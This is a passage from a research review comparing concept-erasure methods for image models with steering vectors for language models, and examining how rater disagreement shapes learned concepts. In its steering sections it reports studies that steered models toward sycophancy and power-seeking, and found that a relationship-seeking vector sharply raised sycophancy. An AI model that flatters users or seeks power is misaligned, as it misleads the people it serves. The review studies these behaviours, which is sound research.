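The ratings also seem to have protected image quality. On ordinary pictures, the unrated token had a worse FID than either the word or HFI. Kim and colleagues describe it as performing between the two, which is true of removal but not of image quality.

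For artistic style, the ratings accounted for much less of the gain. Without them, recognition of the artist was 3.2 points higher, which is 29% of the total gain of about 11 points. It isn't clear whether the 3.2 points refer to Van Gogh or to the average of the three painters, but the percentage is the same either way. The ratings contributed even less to keeping the pictures looking like paintings, since the share of photographs rose by only 1.4 points without them.

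Kim and colleagues also learned a Van Gogh token from real paintings they found on Google, using neither ratings nor the model's own pictures. Recognition was 5.1 points higher with this token than with HFI, but the token still achieved about half of HFI's improvement over the name.

Ratings probably helped more for nudity than for style because the nudity pictures included more bad examples to weed out. CLIP recognised Van Gogh in 96% of the pictures that the unprotected model made in his style, so 50 pictures picked at random would nearly all be good examples. The nudity prompts produced many blurred pictures and some clothed figures, so a random 50 would include plenty that show no nudity.

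If so, a machine could do much of the weeding, as NudeNet did for Shin and colleagues. To separate the benefit of choosing pictures carefully from the benefit of having people choose them, Kim and colleagues could have learned a third token from the 50 pictures with the highest NudeNet scores. Without that comparison, the 70% is best treated as an upper estimate of what human judgment added for nudity. They also did not run the comparison for bleeding, so how much the ratings contributed there is unknown.

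The results have no error bars. Chance variation between pictures is very unlikely to explain a difference between 101 and 14, but the style result is less certain. If the 3.2-point difference is for Van Gogh, it means 127 pictures against 95 out of 1,000, and its 95% interval would run from about 0.5 to 6 points. That interval also leaves out variation between training runs. A different random selection of pictures would produce a different unrated token, which might work noticeably better or worse.

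Kil and colleagues repeated some of their nudity tests three times. For SLD at its strongest setting, the share of acceptable outputs had a standard deviation of 4.0 to 4.8 percentage points, depending on the test set. Their sets had at most 151 prompts, so some of this variation would disappear in a test with 5,000 pictures. Even so, a difference of a few points in a single run is weak evidence.

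### What the scores measure

HFI is supposed to bring a model closer to human judgment, but no one outside the project rated its final outputs. The scores came from NudeNet, Q16, CLIP and ChatGPT, and they measure how far the target disappeared according to those programs, rather than how well the removal matched what people object to. The learned token was also compared with about the weakest verbal description possible, a single word or a painter's name. Kim and colleagues had written a detailed guideline for their raters but did not try any version of it as a description for the removal methods.

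They added the whole-picture classifier because earlier work had counted only exposed body parts, and they noticed that many pictures without any were still sexually provocative. They chose the "body" prompts because even the "sexual" prompts in I2P produced nudity only 16.7% of the time, which makes it hard to tell good methods apart. They used Q16 because they knew of no open-source classifier for horrific images.

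For style, they argue that human judgments of how much removal is enough are highly subjective, while CLIP gives an objective estimate. They also reject LPIPS, a common measure of how different two pictures look, as a test of removal. UCE with the name and SDD with the token had nearly the same LPIPS for the target artists (0.277 and 0.288), but CLIP recognised the artist in 54% of UCE's pictures and 13% of SDD's.

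These are fair reasons to prefer one automatic score to another, but weaker ones for leaving people out of the test, especially since the method assumes that automatic judgments miss things people notice. A test of faithfulness also has to measure disagreement about style or indecency.

#### NudeNet

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that NudeNet's classifier has a high false-positive rate, and chose their threshold of 0.7 with this in mind. NudeNet's two scores are also sometimes inconsistent. After SDD with the token, the detector found exposed body parts in 16 pictures, but the classifier classified only 14 as unsafe. At least two pictures therefore either contained no nudity or should have counted as unsafe under the raters' guideline.

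Later papers describe more of these errors. *VisualErase* (2026) lists things that NudeNet wrongly flags, including male torsos, covered people, armour, puppets and blurring that resembles censorship. The paper instead counts only recognisable explicit content, a stricter rule that raised no false alarms on 83 outputs but missed four of the 19 explicit pictures.

Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, ran NudeNet and the LlavaGuard classifier on the same pictures from FLUX, a newer image model. On one set of adversarial prompts, NudeNet flagged 67.9% of the unprotected model's pictures and LlavaGuard flagged 11.5%. Pictures that NudeNet flagged after removal included clothed people with a bare midriff, shoulders or upper chest. LlavaGuard also makes mistakes, so the true figure may be higher than 11.5%. Farashah and colleagues suggest that FLUX's realistic skin may trigger NudeNet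 more often, in which case NudeNet would make fewer false flags on the older model that Kim and colleagues tested.

NudeNet can also make a removal method look more effective than it is, because it often labels ruined pictures as safe, as Kil and colleagues found. Researchers have started to use other evaluators. *CGCE* (2025) adds ratings from GPT-4o mini, because a fixed list of body parts may not match what people consider unsafe. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) uses a multimodal language model as its main evaluator and keeps NudeNet for comparison with older work.

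Such models are still stand-ins for people. Kil and colleagues checked theirs against 20 participants and found agreement on 82.6% of 328 pictures across eight kinds of harm. Agreement was 76.2% on shocking pictures, the kind closest to the bleeding test.

Errors that affect both sets of pictures equally would tend to reduce the difference between word and token rather than create it. But the result would be misleading if the token changed something else that NudeNet responds to, such as skin texture or whether a figure is recognisable. The sample pictures in the HFI paper show clothed, recognisable people after removal, which is some evidence against this, but Kim and colleagues don't report how many of the 5,000 pictures still showed a person.

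#### Q16, CLIP and ChatGPT

Q16 also has a very high false-positive rate, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. It is a poor test of bleeding in particular, because it flags many kinds of offensive picture and the I2P prompts were about shocking content in general. The raters ranked bloody pictures by how harmful they looked, so the token may represent horror more broadly than the word "bleeding" does. It could then lower the Q16 score without removing more blood than the word does. A broader word such as "gore" might have the same effect.

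Kim and colleagues scored style with a separately trained version of CLIP, rather than the OpenAI version that both the reward model and Stable Diffusion v1.4 use. This made the scoring less circular, but it still compared each picture with phrases such as "in the style of Vincent van Gogh", so the token beat the name on a test defined by the name. The result is good evidence of suppression, but it can't show that the token captured something about the style that the name leaves out.

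Kim and colleagues also found that many pictures CLIP still assigned to Van Gogh had none of his recognisable features. They argue that it matters more whether the pictures CLIP does not assign to him are really free of his style. That argument is reasonable when recognition falls from 96% to 10%, but less reassuring for a difference of 3.2 points, which could consist largely of pictures wrongly assigned to him.

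The ChatGPT evaluation is the weakest of the four. Kim and colleagues gave GPT-4o sample pictures from seven methods, each labelled with the method's name, and asked which was best. It chose SDD with the learned token for all three painters. SDD with the painter's name was not among the seven, so its choice may reflect the removal method rather than the token. For Afremov, GPT-4o praised the pictures as the most realistic, although Kim and colleagues treat photographic realism as a side effect to avoid.

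#### A test with people

A direct test would have cost only about $115, at the rate for the original nudity labels. Three people would have applied the existing guideline to 500 pictures from the model that had unlearned the word and 500 from the one that had unlearned the token, without knowing which was which, giving 3,000 responses in total.

The test should also include prompts for things that raters accept, such as beach scenes, and check whether the model can still draw them. Kim and colleagues measured side effects on ordinary captions, few of which would be close to indecent, so their results don't show whether using the token preserves acceptable images, such as swimsuits, better than using the word does. It may not, because the search for the token used only the pictures with the highest scores.

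### Successors and newer image models

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have replicated HFI on a newer image model or run another test of whether a token learned from ratings removes a harm better than a word does. Researchers have used parts of the method separately.

One part is learning from preferences. *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (2025), a survey of methods published up to May 2025, lists "preference-aligned optimization" among recent advances. But the preferences in this work need not come from people. Park and colleagues, and later Patel and colleagues, trained on pairs of pictures that nobody had rated. Li and colleagues' method, *ReNeg*, draws on human preferences, but these concern general image quality, not harm.

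*SuMa* (2025) describes using textual inversion to learn several tokens for one concept, one after another. For some concepts, the fifth token still made the model draw the target, so a single token need not capture everything the model can produce. In practice, removing what the first three tokens represent was enough to stop later tokens from producing the target too.

Two of HFI's authors, Jinwoo Shin and Juho Lee, also worked on the 2026 method by Kil and colleagues. Its nudity comparison includes an earlier, word-based version of SDD, but not the learned token. On four sets of adversarial prompts, the word-based version still produced fully explicit pictures 4% to 25% of the time. These prompts would be a harder test for the token than "Japan body", where SDD with the word left few unsafe pictures to remove.

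HFI would need some changes to work on a newer model. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) points out that most removal methods don't apply directly to FLUX or Stable Diffusion 3, which have no separate cross-attention layers and encode prompts with T5 as well as CLIP. In FLUX, CLIP supplies only one summary vector for the whole prompt, while T5 encodes the individual tokens. A new word would therefore probably need an embedding in T5 too.

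A token may also have less nudity than violence to remove. Kil and colleagues ran 60 sexual prompts from I2P through unprotected models and judged 68% of the outputs acceptable for Stable Diffusion v1.4 and 92% for FLUX. For violence, they judged 37% and 47% acceptable, so a token learned from ratings of violent pictures would have a much larger share of outputs to improve.

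## Can ratings of text be turned into a vector that steers a language model?

A steering vector usually serves the same purpose in a language model as HFI's learned token does in an image model, although language models can learn new words too. Developers often derive the vector from preference pairs, which are two responses to the same prompt with a label for the preferred one. To suppress a harm, a developer could pair objectionable answers with acceptable ones, find how the model's activations differ between them, and use that difference to steer the model away from the objectionable answers. Unlike in HFI, the acceptable examples would help define the concept.

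### Averaging the difference between paired answers

The simpler way to get a vector is to take an average. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, started with multiple-choice questions that had two answers, one of which showed a behaviour such as sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them). They gave the model each question twice, once followed by the letter of the answer that showed the behaviour and once by the other letter. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) takes the difference between the activations at the two letters and averages it over all the questions:

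$$v = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{(p,\,c_+,\,c_-) \in \mathcal{D}} \bigl[a_L(p, c_+) - a_L(p, c_-)\bigr].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of questions, $p$ is a question, $c_+$ and $c_-$ are the two letters, and $a_L$ is the activation at layer $L$. Because the two texts differ by only one letter, the question's topic and wording largely cancel. The difference between "A" and "B" also averages out if each is the target answer about equally often. Computing a vector takes less than five minutes on one graphics card, because the model only has to read the questions. During generation, the software adds a multiple of $v$ at every position after the user's prompt, or subtracts it to discourage the behaviour.

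Panickssery and colleagues tried this for seven behaviours on Llama 2 Chat, a family of open models from 2023. The vectors changed both the model's choices on new questions and its free-form answers, which GPT-4 scored. Adding large multiples of a vector made the writing worse. The method failed in at least one case, where adding the sycophancy vector to the 13-billion-parameter version slightly lowered the sycophancy score, from 0.63 to 0.60.

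They also compared the vectors with written instructions. For five of the seven behaviours in the same model, subtracting the vector reduced the average probability of the target answer more than instructing the model to do the opposite. The difference was largest for refusal, where the probability fell from 0.78 to 0.56 with the vector and to 0.74 with the instruction. The other differences were 0.08 or less, and each behaviour was tested on only 50 questions. For four behaviours, using both reduced the probability further than either alone. When the aim was to encourage a behaviour, the instruction did better than the vector for three of the seven.

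### Training the vector on complete answers

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* that the activations at an answer letter can misrepresent what the model would go on to write. In one example from the data for a "wealth-seeking" vector, a user has found buried gold worth billions and asks whether to keep it in secret or tell the authorities. When Cao and colleagues appended "(A)", the letter for keeping it, and added the CAA vector for wealth-seeking, the model went on to advise the user not to claim the gold.

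One example doesn't show how often this happens, but the objection is reasonable. A model can represent an answer as greedy without being likely to give it.

Their alternative, bi-directional preference optimization (BiPO), uses complete answers and finds the vector by gradient descent, with the model's weights frozen. For a question $q$ and an answer $r$, let

$$g_d(r) = \log \pi\bigl(r \mid A_L(q) + d\,v\bigr) - \log \pi\bigl(r \mid A_L(q)\bigr)$$

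be the change that the vector makes to the log-probability of the answer. $A_L(q)$ stands for the activations at layer $L$, $\pi$ is the probability that the remaining layers compute from them, and $d$ is 1 when the vector is added and $-1$ when it is subtracted. Training minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{d,\,(q,\,r_+,\,r_-)}\Bigl[\log \sigma\bigl(d\,\beta\,[\,g_d(r_+) - g_d(r_-)\,]\bigr)\Bigr],$$

where $r_+$ is the answer that shows the target behaviour and $r_-$ is the one that shows its opposite. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, used much as DUO uses it for pictures. The "preferred" answer in these pairs is simply the one with the target behaviour, even when the behaviour is something nobody would want. Cao and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1.

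Suppose the model gives two answers these invented log-probabilities:

| Answer | No vector | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the behaviour ($r_+$) | −40 | −35 | −43 |
| Shows the opposite ($r_-$) | −38 | −41 | −37 |

Each training step either adds or subtracts $v$, chosen at random. If $v$ is added, the first answer gains 5 and the second loses 3, a difference of 8. Multiplying by $\beta$ gives 0.8, so the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.8) = 0.37$. If $v$ is subtracted, the changes are $-3$ and $+1$, a difference of $-4$. The factor $d = -1$ turns this into 4, and multiplying by $\beta$ gives 0.4, so the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.4) = 0.51$. This loss is higher because subtracting $v$ separates the two answers less than adding it does. In either case, the software then adjusts $v$ slightly to reduce the loss.

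The vector starts at zero, where the loss is $\log 2 = 0.69$ for every pair. At that point, adding the vector and subtracting it give the same training update, because $d$ enters the loss twice and its sign cancels. The updates differ only when the vector is large enough that subtracting it no longer has exactly the opposite effect of adding it. Training in both directions should therefore matter most to a developer who wants to subtract a strong vector to suppress a harm.

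Cao and colleagues trained a vector for each of four personas, on 307 to 642 pairs, and had GPT-4 score Llama 2's answers from 1 to 4. The average score for power-seeking was 1.67 without a vector, 2.38 with the vector added and 1.20 with it subtracted. Another vector was meant to make the model accept changes that would leave it less helpful, harmless and honest. Adding it raised the score only from 1.50 to 1.62.

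BiPO moved the scores over a wider range than CAA across the personas. It also did better than an averaging method that used free-form answers, so the gain probably came from the training and not just from replacing letters with full answers. BiPO's vectors substantially improved accuracy on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions, while the averaged vectors made little difference. The persona vectors left accuracy on a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge almost unchanged, at 45% to 46%.

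However, the persona scores are not an independent check, because GPT-4's instructions included sample answers from the same datasets to illustrate the highest and lowest scores. The scores therefore partly measure how closely the model's answers matched the datasets' portrayal of each persona.

### Does training beat averaging?

Later work gives mixed evidence. La Cava and Tagarelli (2025), in *Toward Preference-aligned Large Language Models via Residual-based Model Steering*, returned to averaging, with only 100 preference pairs. Their method, PALRS, runs the model on the preferred and rejected answers and averages its activations for each group at the formatting tokens that follow the text. It computes the difference between the two averages at many layers and positions, keeps the difference with the largest projection onto the average for preferred answers, and rescales it to the length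 of that average.

The pairs concerned mathematics and programming, and the preferred answer was meant to be the more correct one. Across five open models with one to eight billion parameters, the mathematics vector raised scores on school maths problems by an average of 7 percentage points, and the programming vector raised scores on coding tasks by the same amount. The eight-billion-parameter Llama model's scores rose from 72% to 82% in mathematics and from 78% to 80% in programming.

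La Cava and Tagarelli compared PALRS with direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method that changes a model's weights to favour the preferred answers. PALRS did at least as well on mathematics, even though DPO trained on up to 10,000 pairs. For the same Llama model, making the mathematics vector took about 25 seconds, while DPO took 2,444 seconds.

These results come from the best settings found in a search, and a vector that was too strong hurt performance in every model. A developer who had to choose the strength in advance might gain less. La Cava and Tagarelli never subtract the vector, because they want to encourage good answers rather than remove bad ones, so their results don't show that a vector built from 100 pairs can suppress anything.

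In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) compared seven methods, including CAA and BiPO. They made vectors for 20 human values, such as tradition, achievement and caring, and measured how much more often the steered model chose the answer that expressed the value. They also tested whether the vectors were related to one another as the values are in people. In the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, the values form a circle, with compatible ones side by side and conflicting ones opposite. For each pair of values, they compared the similarity of the two vectors with the similarity that the circle predicts. They measured the overall match with a rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect match.

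| Measure | Model | CAA | BiPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in choosing the target answer (percentage points) | Qwen3.5-9B | 11.7 | 8.9 |
| Gain in choosing the target answer (percentage points) | Llama 3.1-8B | 17.6 | 6.3 |
| Match with the theory | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| Match with the theory | Llama 3.1-8B | 0.50 | 0.11 |

BiPO's match with the theory was too weak to distinguish from chance, and weaker than that of the models' unsteered activations (0.22 and 0.24). This seems to matter in practice, because steering towards one value with an averaged vector tended to raise compatible values and lower opposing ones, while trained vectors affected other values in a much less orderly way. The equivalent for a developer who subtracts a vector for one harm would be unpredictable changes in how the model handles related subjects.

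The accuracy results seem to contradict those of Cao and colleagues, but the tests differed. Cao and colleagues scored free-form answers from chat models, while Abootorabi and colleagues measured accuracy in models without instruction tuning, which had to pick one of two answers. These models have had less training to disown a greedy answer, so the mismatch in the gold example should be less common. Abootorabi and colleagues also chose the layer for every method by how well it separated the activations of the two kinds of answer, which may favour methods that average those activations. In an instruction-tuned version of Qwen, the match with the theory fell to 0.24 for CAA and to about zero for BiPO.

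The data may also have inflated the accuracy gains. People had written most of the answers that expressed a value, while a language model wrote the opposing ones, so a vector could raise the score by steering towards answers that sound human. To check for this, Abootorabi and colleagues had a model rewrite both kinds of answer. Averaged vectors still matched the theory better than trained ones, but the researchers did not repeat the accuracy test. The comparison with the theory was already less vulnerable to this problem, because they first subtracted the average of all 20 vectors, which would remove most of a difference in style common to every value.

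### Vectors built from a written trait

A developer can also make a vector without collecting any preferences. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes persona vectors, which need only a description of a trait in ordinary language. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced them in 2025. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, followed the same recipe for a range of writing preferences:

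1. They wrote a one-line definition, such as "use similes in the response".
2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet turned the definition into instructions to show the trait and instructions to avoid it, along with everyday questions such as how to make good coffee.
3. The model they wanted to steer answered the questions under both sets of instructions.
4. GPT-4.1-mini scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait. They kept answers above 50 as positive examples and answers below 50 as negative ones.
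5. They averaged the activations over each group and subtracted one average from the other.

People decide only what the definition says. A language model interprets it, another model produces the examples, and a third selects the ones that fit. The resulting vector therefore encodes a verbal description. It closely resembles the token that Kim and colleagues learned without ratings, except that here an automatic judge removes poor examples.

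The results varied widely across 36 preferences and two models with seven to eight billion parameters. Bullet points, a formal tone and rhetorical questions were among the easiest to steer, while rhyme, screenplay format and writing in the third person were among the hardest. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that vectors work best for features that affect a whole text and that models already tend to produce. If that is right, a vector may work poorly for a harm that depends on one remark in an otherwise ordinary answer, although they did not test any harms.

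Many vectors also became less effective when the model had to write summaries or emails instead of answering short questions, though the tweet-style vector became much more effective. A vector that works on the prompts used to make it may therefore fail on other tasks. Some of the change may come from the scoring, however, because GPT-4o judged the writing tasks on a different scale.

Combining vectors caused further problems. When Subbiah and colleagues applied two at once, the average score for the traits fell by 16 to 40 points out of 100, depending on the model and how the vectors were combined. In Qwen, the method that kept the text most coherent also weakened the traits the most. With four vectors on the writing tasks, most methods produced text that showed the traits weakly or not at all. A developer who split a broad harm into parts, as Kil and colleagues did for pictures, would face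 the same difficulty if every part needed its own vector.

In *Steerable Chatbots*, Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues (2026) give users some influence over a vector of this kind. GPT-4o wrote example answers for people at each end of a preference, such as luxury and budget restaurants, and the researchers trained a simple classifier on the chatbot's activations to find the direction between the two ends. In one version of the chatbot, users choose between answers generated at different strengths until the software settles on one. These choices are ratings of the model's own outputs, but they set only the vector's strength, and GPT-4o's examples still determine what "luxury" means.

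Bo and colleagues argue that this helps people whose preferences are hard to put into words. It may help someone who can't say *how much* luxury they want, but it doesn't help with a preference that has no name, because the developer has to name both ends of the scale before anyone can move between them. In a study with 14 users, the steerable versions showed some promise of matching preferences better than prompting alone.

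### Four weeks with a steered chatbot

The most thorough test of a BiPO vector on people concerns chatbots that try to befriend their users. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) trained a vector on Llama 3.1 70B to make the model more or less "relationship-seeking". They wrote a rubric that covered humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of personal interest in the user. Three language models used the rubric to write 5,510 test cases, and a fourth filtered out the poor ones. The cases yielded about 16,000 preference pairs, in which the relationship-seeking answer always counted as preferred. No person expressed these preferences, so this vector also encodes a written description.

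In a preliminary study, 297 people checked the result by rating conversations on scales such as cold to warm and tool to friend, and by ranking answers generated at different strengths of the vector. The more of the vector the researchers added, the more relationship-seeking the model seemed, with little loss of coherence. This is good evidence that a vector learned from a rubric can produce a quality that people recognise. But the rating scales closely followed the rubric, so participants could only confirm that the model had acquired the quality the rubric described, and did not decide which kinds of friendliness were objectionable.

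Kirk and colleagues also compared the vector with written prompts that asked for different degrees of relationship-seeking. Each increase in the vector's strength raised an automatic score by 2.39 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.78 for the equivalent change in GPT-4o's prompt and 1.83 in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Because the vector was in Llama, this comparison can't separate the effect of the method from that of the model. The vector was also harder to override. When simulated users asked the model to change its manner mid-conversation, the prompted models' scores shifted by about four points and the steered model's by less than 0.25. That test used strengths of $\pm 1.5$, beyond the range of $-1$ to $1$ used in the main trials.

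The vector also made the model more sycophantic, which the rubric was not meant to specify. The rate of sycophantic answers rose from 36.9% at the lowest strength to 88.6% at the highest. Perhaps friendly answers in the training pairs tended to agree with the user, or warmth and agreement were already linked in the model.

In the main trial, 2,028 adults in the UK signed up to talk to one version of the model every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 talked to the model only once. Over the four weeks, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 7.4 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale, but no more helpful. They liked a moderate strength of 0.5 best. The advantage in engagement fell from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth.

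Relationship-seeking also left people about 6 points sadder when each week's conversations ended and about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in the future. It had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health.

The falling ratings suggest that methods that learn from quick judgments can mislead. A vector trained on first-day ratings would probably have made the model more relationship-seeking, but those ratings exaggerated how much people would enjoy such a model later. Kirk and colleagues make the same criticism of the short-term preferences that developers commonly use in training. The problem is probably smaller for ratings of pictures, since a rater who finds a picture indecent today is likely to find it indecent next month.

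### Who supplied the labels?

Research on steering vectors often uses the word "preference" for pairs that don't record anyone's preference. For example, Cao and colleagues refer to "human preference data", but their persona pairs come from Anthropic's Model-Written Evaluation Datasets. People may have written some of these pairs, since Panickssery and colleagues describe part of the same collection as human-written. Even then, the label records which answer was meant to show the behaviour, not which one somebody liked or objected to after reading both.

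| Study | Source of the labels | Who or what judged the steered model |
|---|---|---|
| Panickssery and colleagues | Mostly questions written by people; GPT-4 wrote those on refusal and hallucination | Answer keys and GPT-4 |
| Cao and colleagues | For personas, a collection partly written by a language model; for truthfulness, a benchmark's answer key | GPT-4 and an answer key |
| La Cava and Tagarelli | Two datasets that prefer the more correct answer; labellers not stated | Maths and coding benchmarks |
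| Abootorabi and colleagues | Mostly crowdworkers, who labelled arguments by value; a language model wrote the opposing answers | Answer keys |
| Subbiah and colleagues | Language models following a written definition | Language models |
| Bo and colleagues | GPT-4o, given the name of a preference | An automatic similarity measure and 14 users |
| Kirk and colleagues | Language models following a written rubric | Language models, then 297 people and 3,534 more in the trials |

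None of these studies learned a vector from people's ratings of a model's own answers or used a reward model to label the pairs. The crowdworkers' labels come closest to ratings, since they read each argument and decided which values it expressed. But they chose from a fixed list of named values, and the arguments came from sources such as newspaper editorials and political discussions rather than from the model.

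Mathematically, CAA and BiPO could use ratings, because they need only pairs of texts, regardless of who labelled them. People could read pairs of answers from one model and mark the one they find more objectionable, and a developer could train a BiPO vector on their choices. Bo and colleagues similarly suggest learning vectors for personal preferences from each user's positive and negative ratings of a chatbot's responses, but they did not try it.

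For comparison, the developer could train a second vector on the same pairs, using labels from a language model that follows the raters' written guideline. If the two sets of labels mostly agreed, the vectors would be nearly the same and the guideline would have been enough. The pairs on which people and the language model disagreed would be the informative ones.

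## What happens to the learned concept when raters disagree?

HFI turns several people's judgments into one token, so it has to settle their disagreements at some step. Kim and colleagues warn that significant disagreement can compromise the learning process, and they call for careful data collection and reward modelling. For nudity, they used the written guideline to reduce disagreement, and they say it raised agreement among the five raters. They give agreement figures only for ratings made with the guideline, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

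### How far the five raters agreed

The two figures are a Fleiss' kappa of 0.50 and a Randolph's kappa of 0.67. Both start from the observed agreement $P_o$, which is how often two raters gave the same picture the same label, and correct for the agreement $P_e$ that guessing would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}.$$

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. The measures differ in how they calculate chance agreement, $P_e$. Randolph's kappa treats every label as equally likely, so with two labels $P_e$ is 0.5. Fleiss' kappa uses the proportions of the labels in the data. If 80% of the labels are "nudity" and 20% are the other label, $P_e$ is 0.68 ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2$), so Fleiss' kappa is lower than Randolph's for the same observed agreement, unless agreement is perfect.

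If Kim and colleagues computed both values on the final verdict (nudity or not), a Randolph's kappa of 0.67 means that two raters agreed on about 84% of the pictures. Combined with the Fleiss' kappa of 0.50, this implies that one verdict made up roughly four-fifths of the labels, though we can't tell which one from these figures. DIVE's much lower agreement of 0.24 is not comparable, because its creators deliberately chose contested pictures.

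The 450 pictures received only 650 responses, so at least 250 of them must have had a single rating. The numbers would fit exactly if all five people rated the same 50 pictures and each rated another 80 alone. The reward model therefore learns about most disagreements indirectly, when similar pictures get opposite labels from different people. Those labels could differ because the raters disagree or because the pictures differ, and the data don't distinguish between the two.

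### What happens to a contested picture

Suppose that raters have no rule about artworks, and that all of them object to pornography while 60% object to nudes in paintings. A reward model trained on their yes-or-no labels will score the pornographic pictures near 1 and the paintings near 0.6. Suppose also that 100 of the 1,000 generated pictures are pornographic, 100 are paintings of nudes, and nobody objects to the other 800. The paintings' influence on the token depends on how the developer uses the scores.

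| Rule for choosing training pictures | Pornography | Painted nudes |
|---|---|---|
| Draw from all 1,000 in proportion to score | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| Draw from the 50 highest scores, as in HFI | 100% | 0% |
| Take a majority vote on each picture, then draw from all that fail | 50% | 50% |

A majority vote treats the paintings like pornography and ignores the 40% of raters who accept them, while HFI's rule leaves the paintings out and ignores the 60% who object. HFI's rule would have left them out even if 90% had objected, as long as 50 pictures scored higher. But if the prompts had produced only 20 pornographic pictures, 30 paintings would have made the top 50 and received 47% of the draws. The paintings' influence therefore depends on how many uncontested pictures the prompts produce, a number unrelated to raters' opinions of paintings.

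Kim and colleagues' nudity prompts probably produced plenty of uncontested pictures. Even if "nudity" was the rarer verdict, it would apply to about 200 of the 1,000 pictures, four times the 50 places. In their data, this problem mainly affects pictures of partly covered bodies, where the guideline left raters the most discretion.

Even if painted nudes are left out when the token is learned, removing the token may stop the model from drawing them, because a token learned from pornography also represents bare skin. Whether this happens depends on which concepts the image model associates with each other. The method was originally motivated by cases that a word like "nudity" can't settle, such as a painted masterpiece, but a token built from the clearest cases hardly represents the boundary between acceptable and objectionable nudity either.

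Rankings lose information in a different way. If half the raters rank a picture of a bleeding man as the most harmful of five and half rank it as the least, the Bradley-Terry model gives it a middling score, similar to that of a picture everyone ranks third.

A developer could test this by collecting about 20 ratings for each of a few hundred pictures and learning one token under each of the three rules in the table. New raters would then judge what each token makes the model draw, and what the model still draws when asked for a painted nude after the learned concept is removed. If HFI's rule works as the example suggests, its token should produce few pictures that divide people, and whether the model still draws a painting should depend little on the share of people who object to it. Kim and colleagues report no such test. A quicker check would be to count how many of their 50 top pictures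 at least one rater had called acceptable.

### A token for each group

The simplest alternative is to divide the raters into groups and learn a token from each group's ratings. This would be cheap at HFI's prices, but choosing the groups is difficult. Age, gender and ethnicity are easy to record, but they explain little of the disagreement in DIVE. In their 2024 report on those data, Rastogi and colleagues also compared agreement within a group to agreement with raters outside it, using single characteristics to define the groups. A ratio of 1.00 would mean no difference. The highest ratio was only 1.12, for Black raters, while men and East Asian raters both had ratios of 0.98. Combining characteristics can produce more distinctive groups, but each extra characteristic leaves fewer people in a group.

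A developer could instead group people by how they rate. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) describes a method that clusters raters by their agreement with one another and trains a model on the clusters. On several collections of subjectively labelled text, the method predicted labels better than a majority-vote model or models of individual raters. It seems well suited to learned tokens, because a few clusters would need only a few tokens. But measuring agreement requires raters to judge many of the same pictures, and HFI's five raters had few in common.

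A developer with several tokens can remove them all, but then the model follows whichever group is strictest about each kind of picture. If each user gets one token instead, somebody has to decide which group the user belongs to.

### Predicting each rater separately

In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) predict each rater's labels separately before combining them. Their network has a shared part that reads the text and a separate output layer for each rater. Each label trains the shared part and the output layer of the rater who gave it. The network then predicts how every rater would label a new text, including raters who never saw it, and the developer can combine these predictions in any way.

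On 27,665 social media posts that 18 people had labelled for hate speech, the network predicted the majority's label slightly better than a model trained on majority votes, with an F1 score of 59.5 against 57.3. (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 100.) Training took about 22 minutes, compared with 20 for the majority-vote model and 158 for 18 separate models.

The method needs a lot of labels from each person. The 18 raters had labelled about 4,800 posts each. On a second dataset, about emotions, some of the 82 raters gave fewer than 100 labels, and the majority-vote model did better on four of six emotions. When Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues kept only the 53 people with more than 1,000 labels, their method did better on four of six, although the score ranges largely overlapped. HFI's nudity raters gave about 130 labels each. Judgments about one concept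 may take fewer examples to learn than judgments about hate speech in general, but 130 per person is still very few for learning five people's separate standards.

Other researchers have trained models to predict the whole distribution of opinions, such as 60% "toxic", 30% "not toxic" and 10% "unsure". For yes-or-no labels, HFI's reward model already does this, but selecting the top 50 then discards any split opinion. A distribution would add more if people rated harm from 0 to 4, since an average of 2 could mean that everyone is mildly bothered or that half are appalled and half don't mind.

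### Choosing a jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) mainly criticizes models that predict a distribution of ratings for showing how many people disagree but not who they are. In its method, the developer chooses whose opinions count and in what proportion, for example six women and six men. A model then predicts how individual raters with those characteristics would vote.

The model combines a learned vector for the text with one for the rater and one for the rater's demographic groups. The group vector helps when a person has given few ratings, and the rater vector captures how that person differs from the group. To judge a new comment, the software draws 100 juries that match the developer's specification and averages the predicted scores within each jury. It then takes the median of these averages, so a few unusual juries can't determine the result.

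Gordon and colleagues trained their jury model on 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280. A standard model, which predicts the same rating for everyone, missed an individual's rating by 0.90 points on average. Adding the rater's demographic groups as an input reduced the error to 0.81, and adding the rater's identity reduced it to 0.61. Individual differences therefore mattered more than group differences, as they did in DIVE. The standard model was also much worse for some groups than for others, with an error of 1.12 for Black raters and 0.83 for Asian raters. The jury model's errors for those groups were 0.65 and 0.62.

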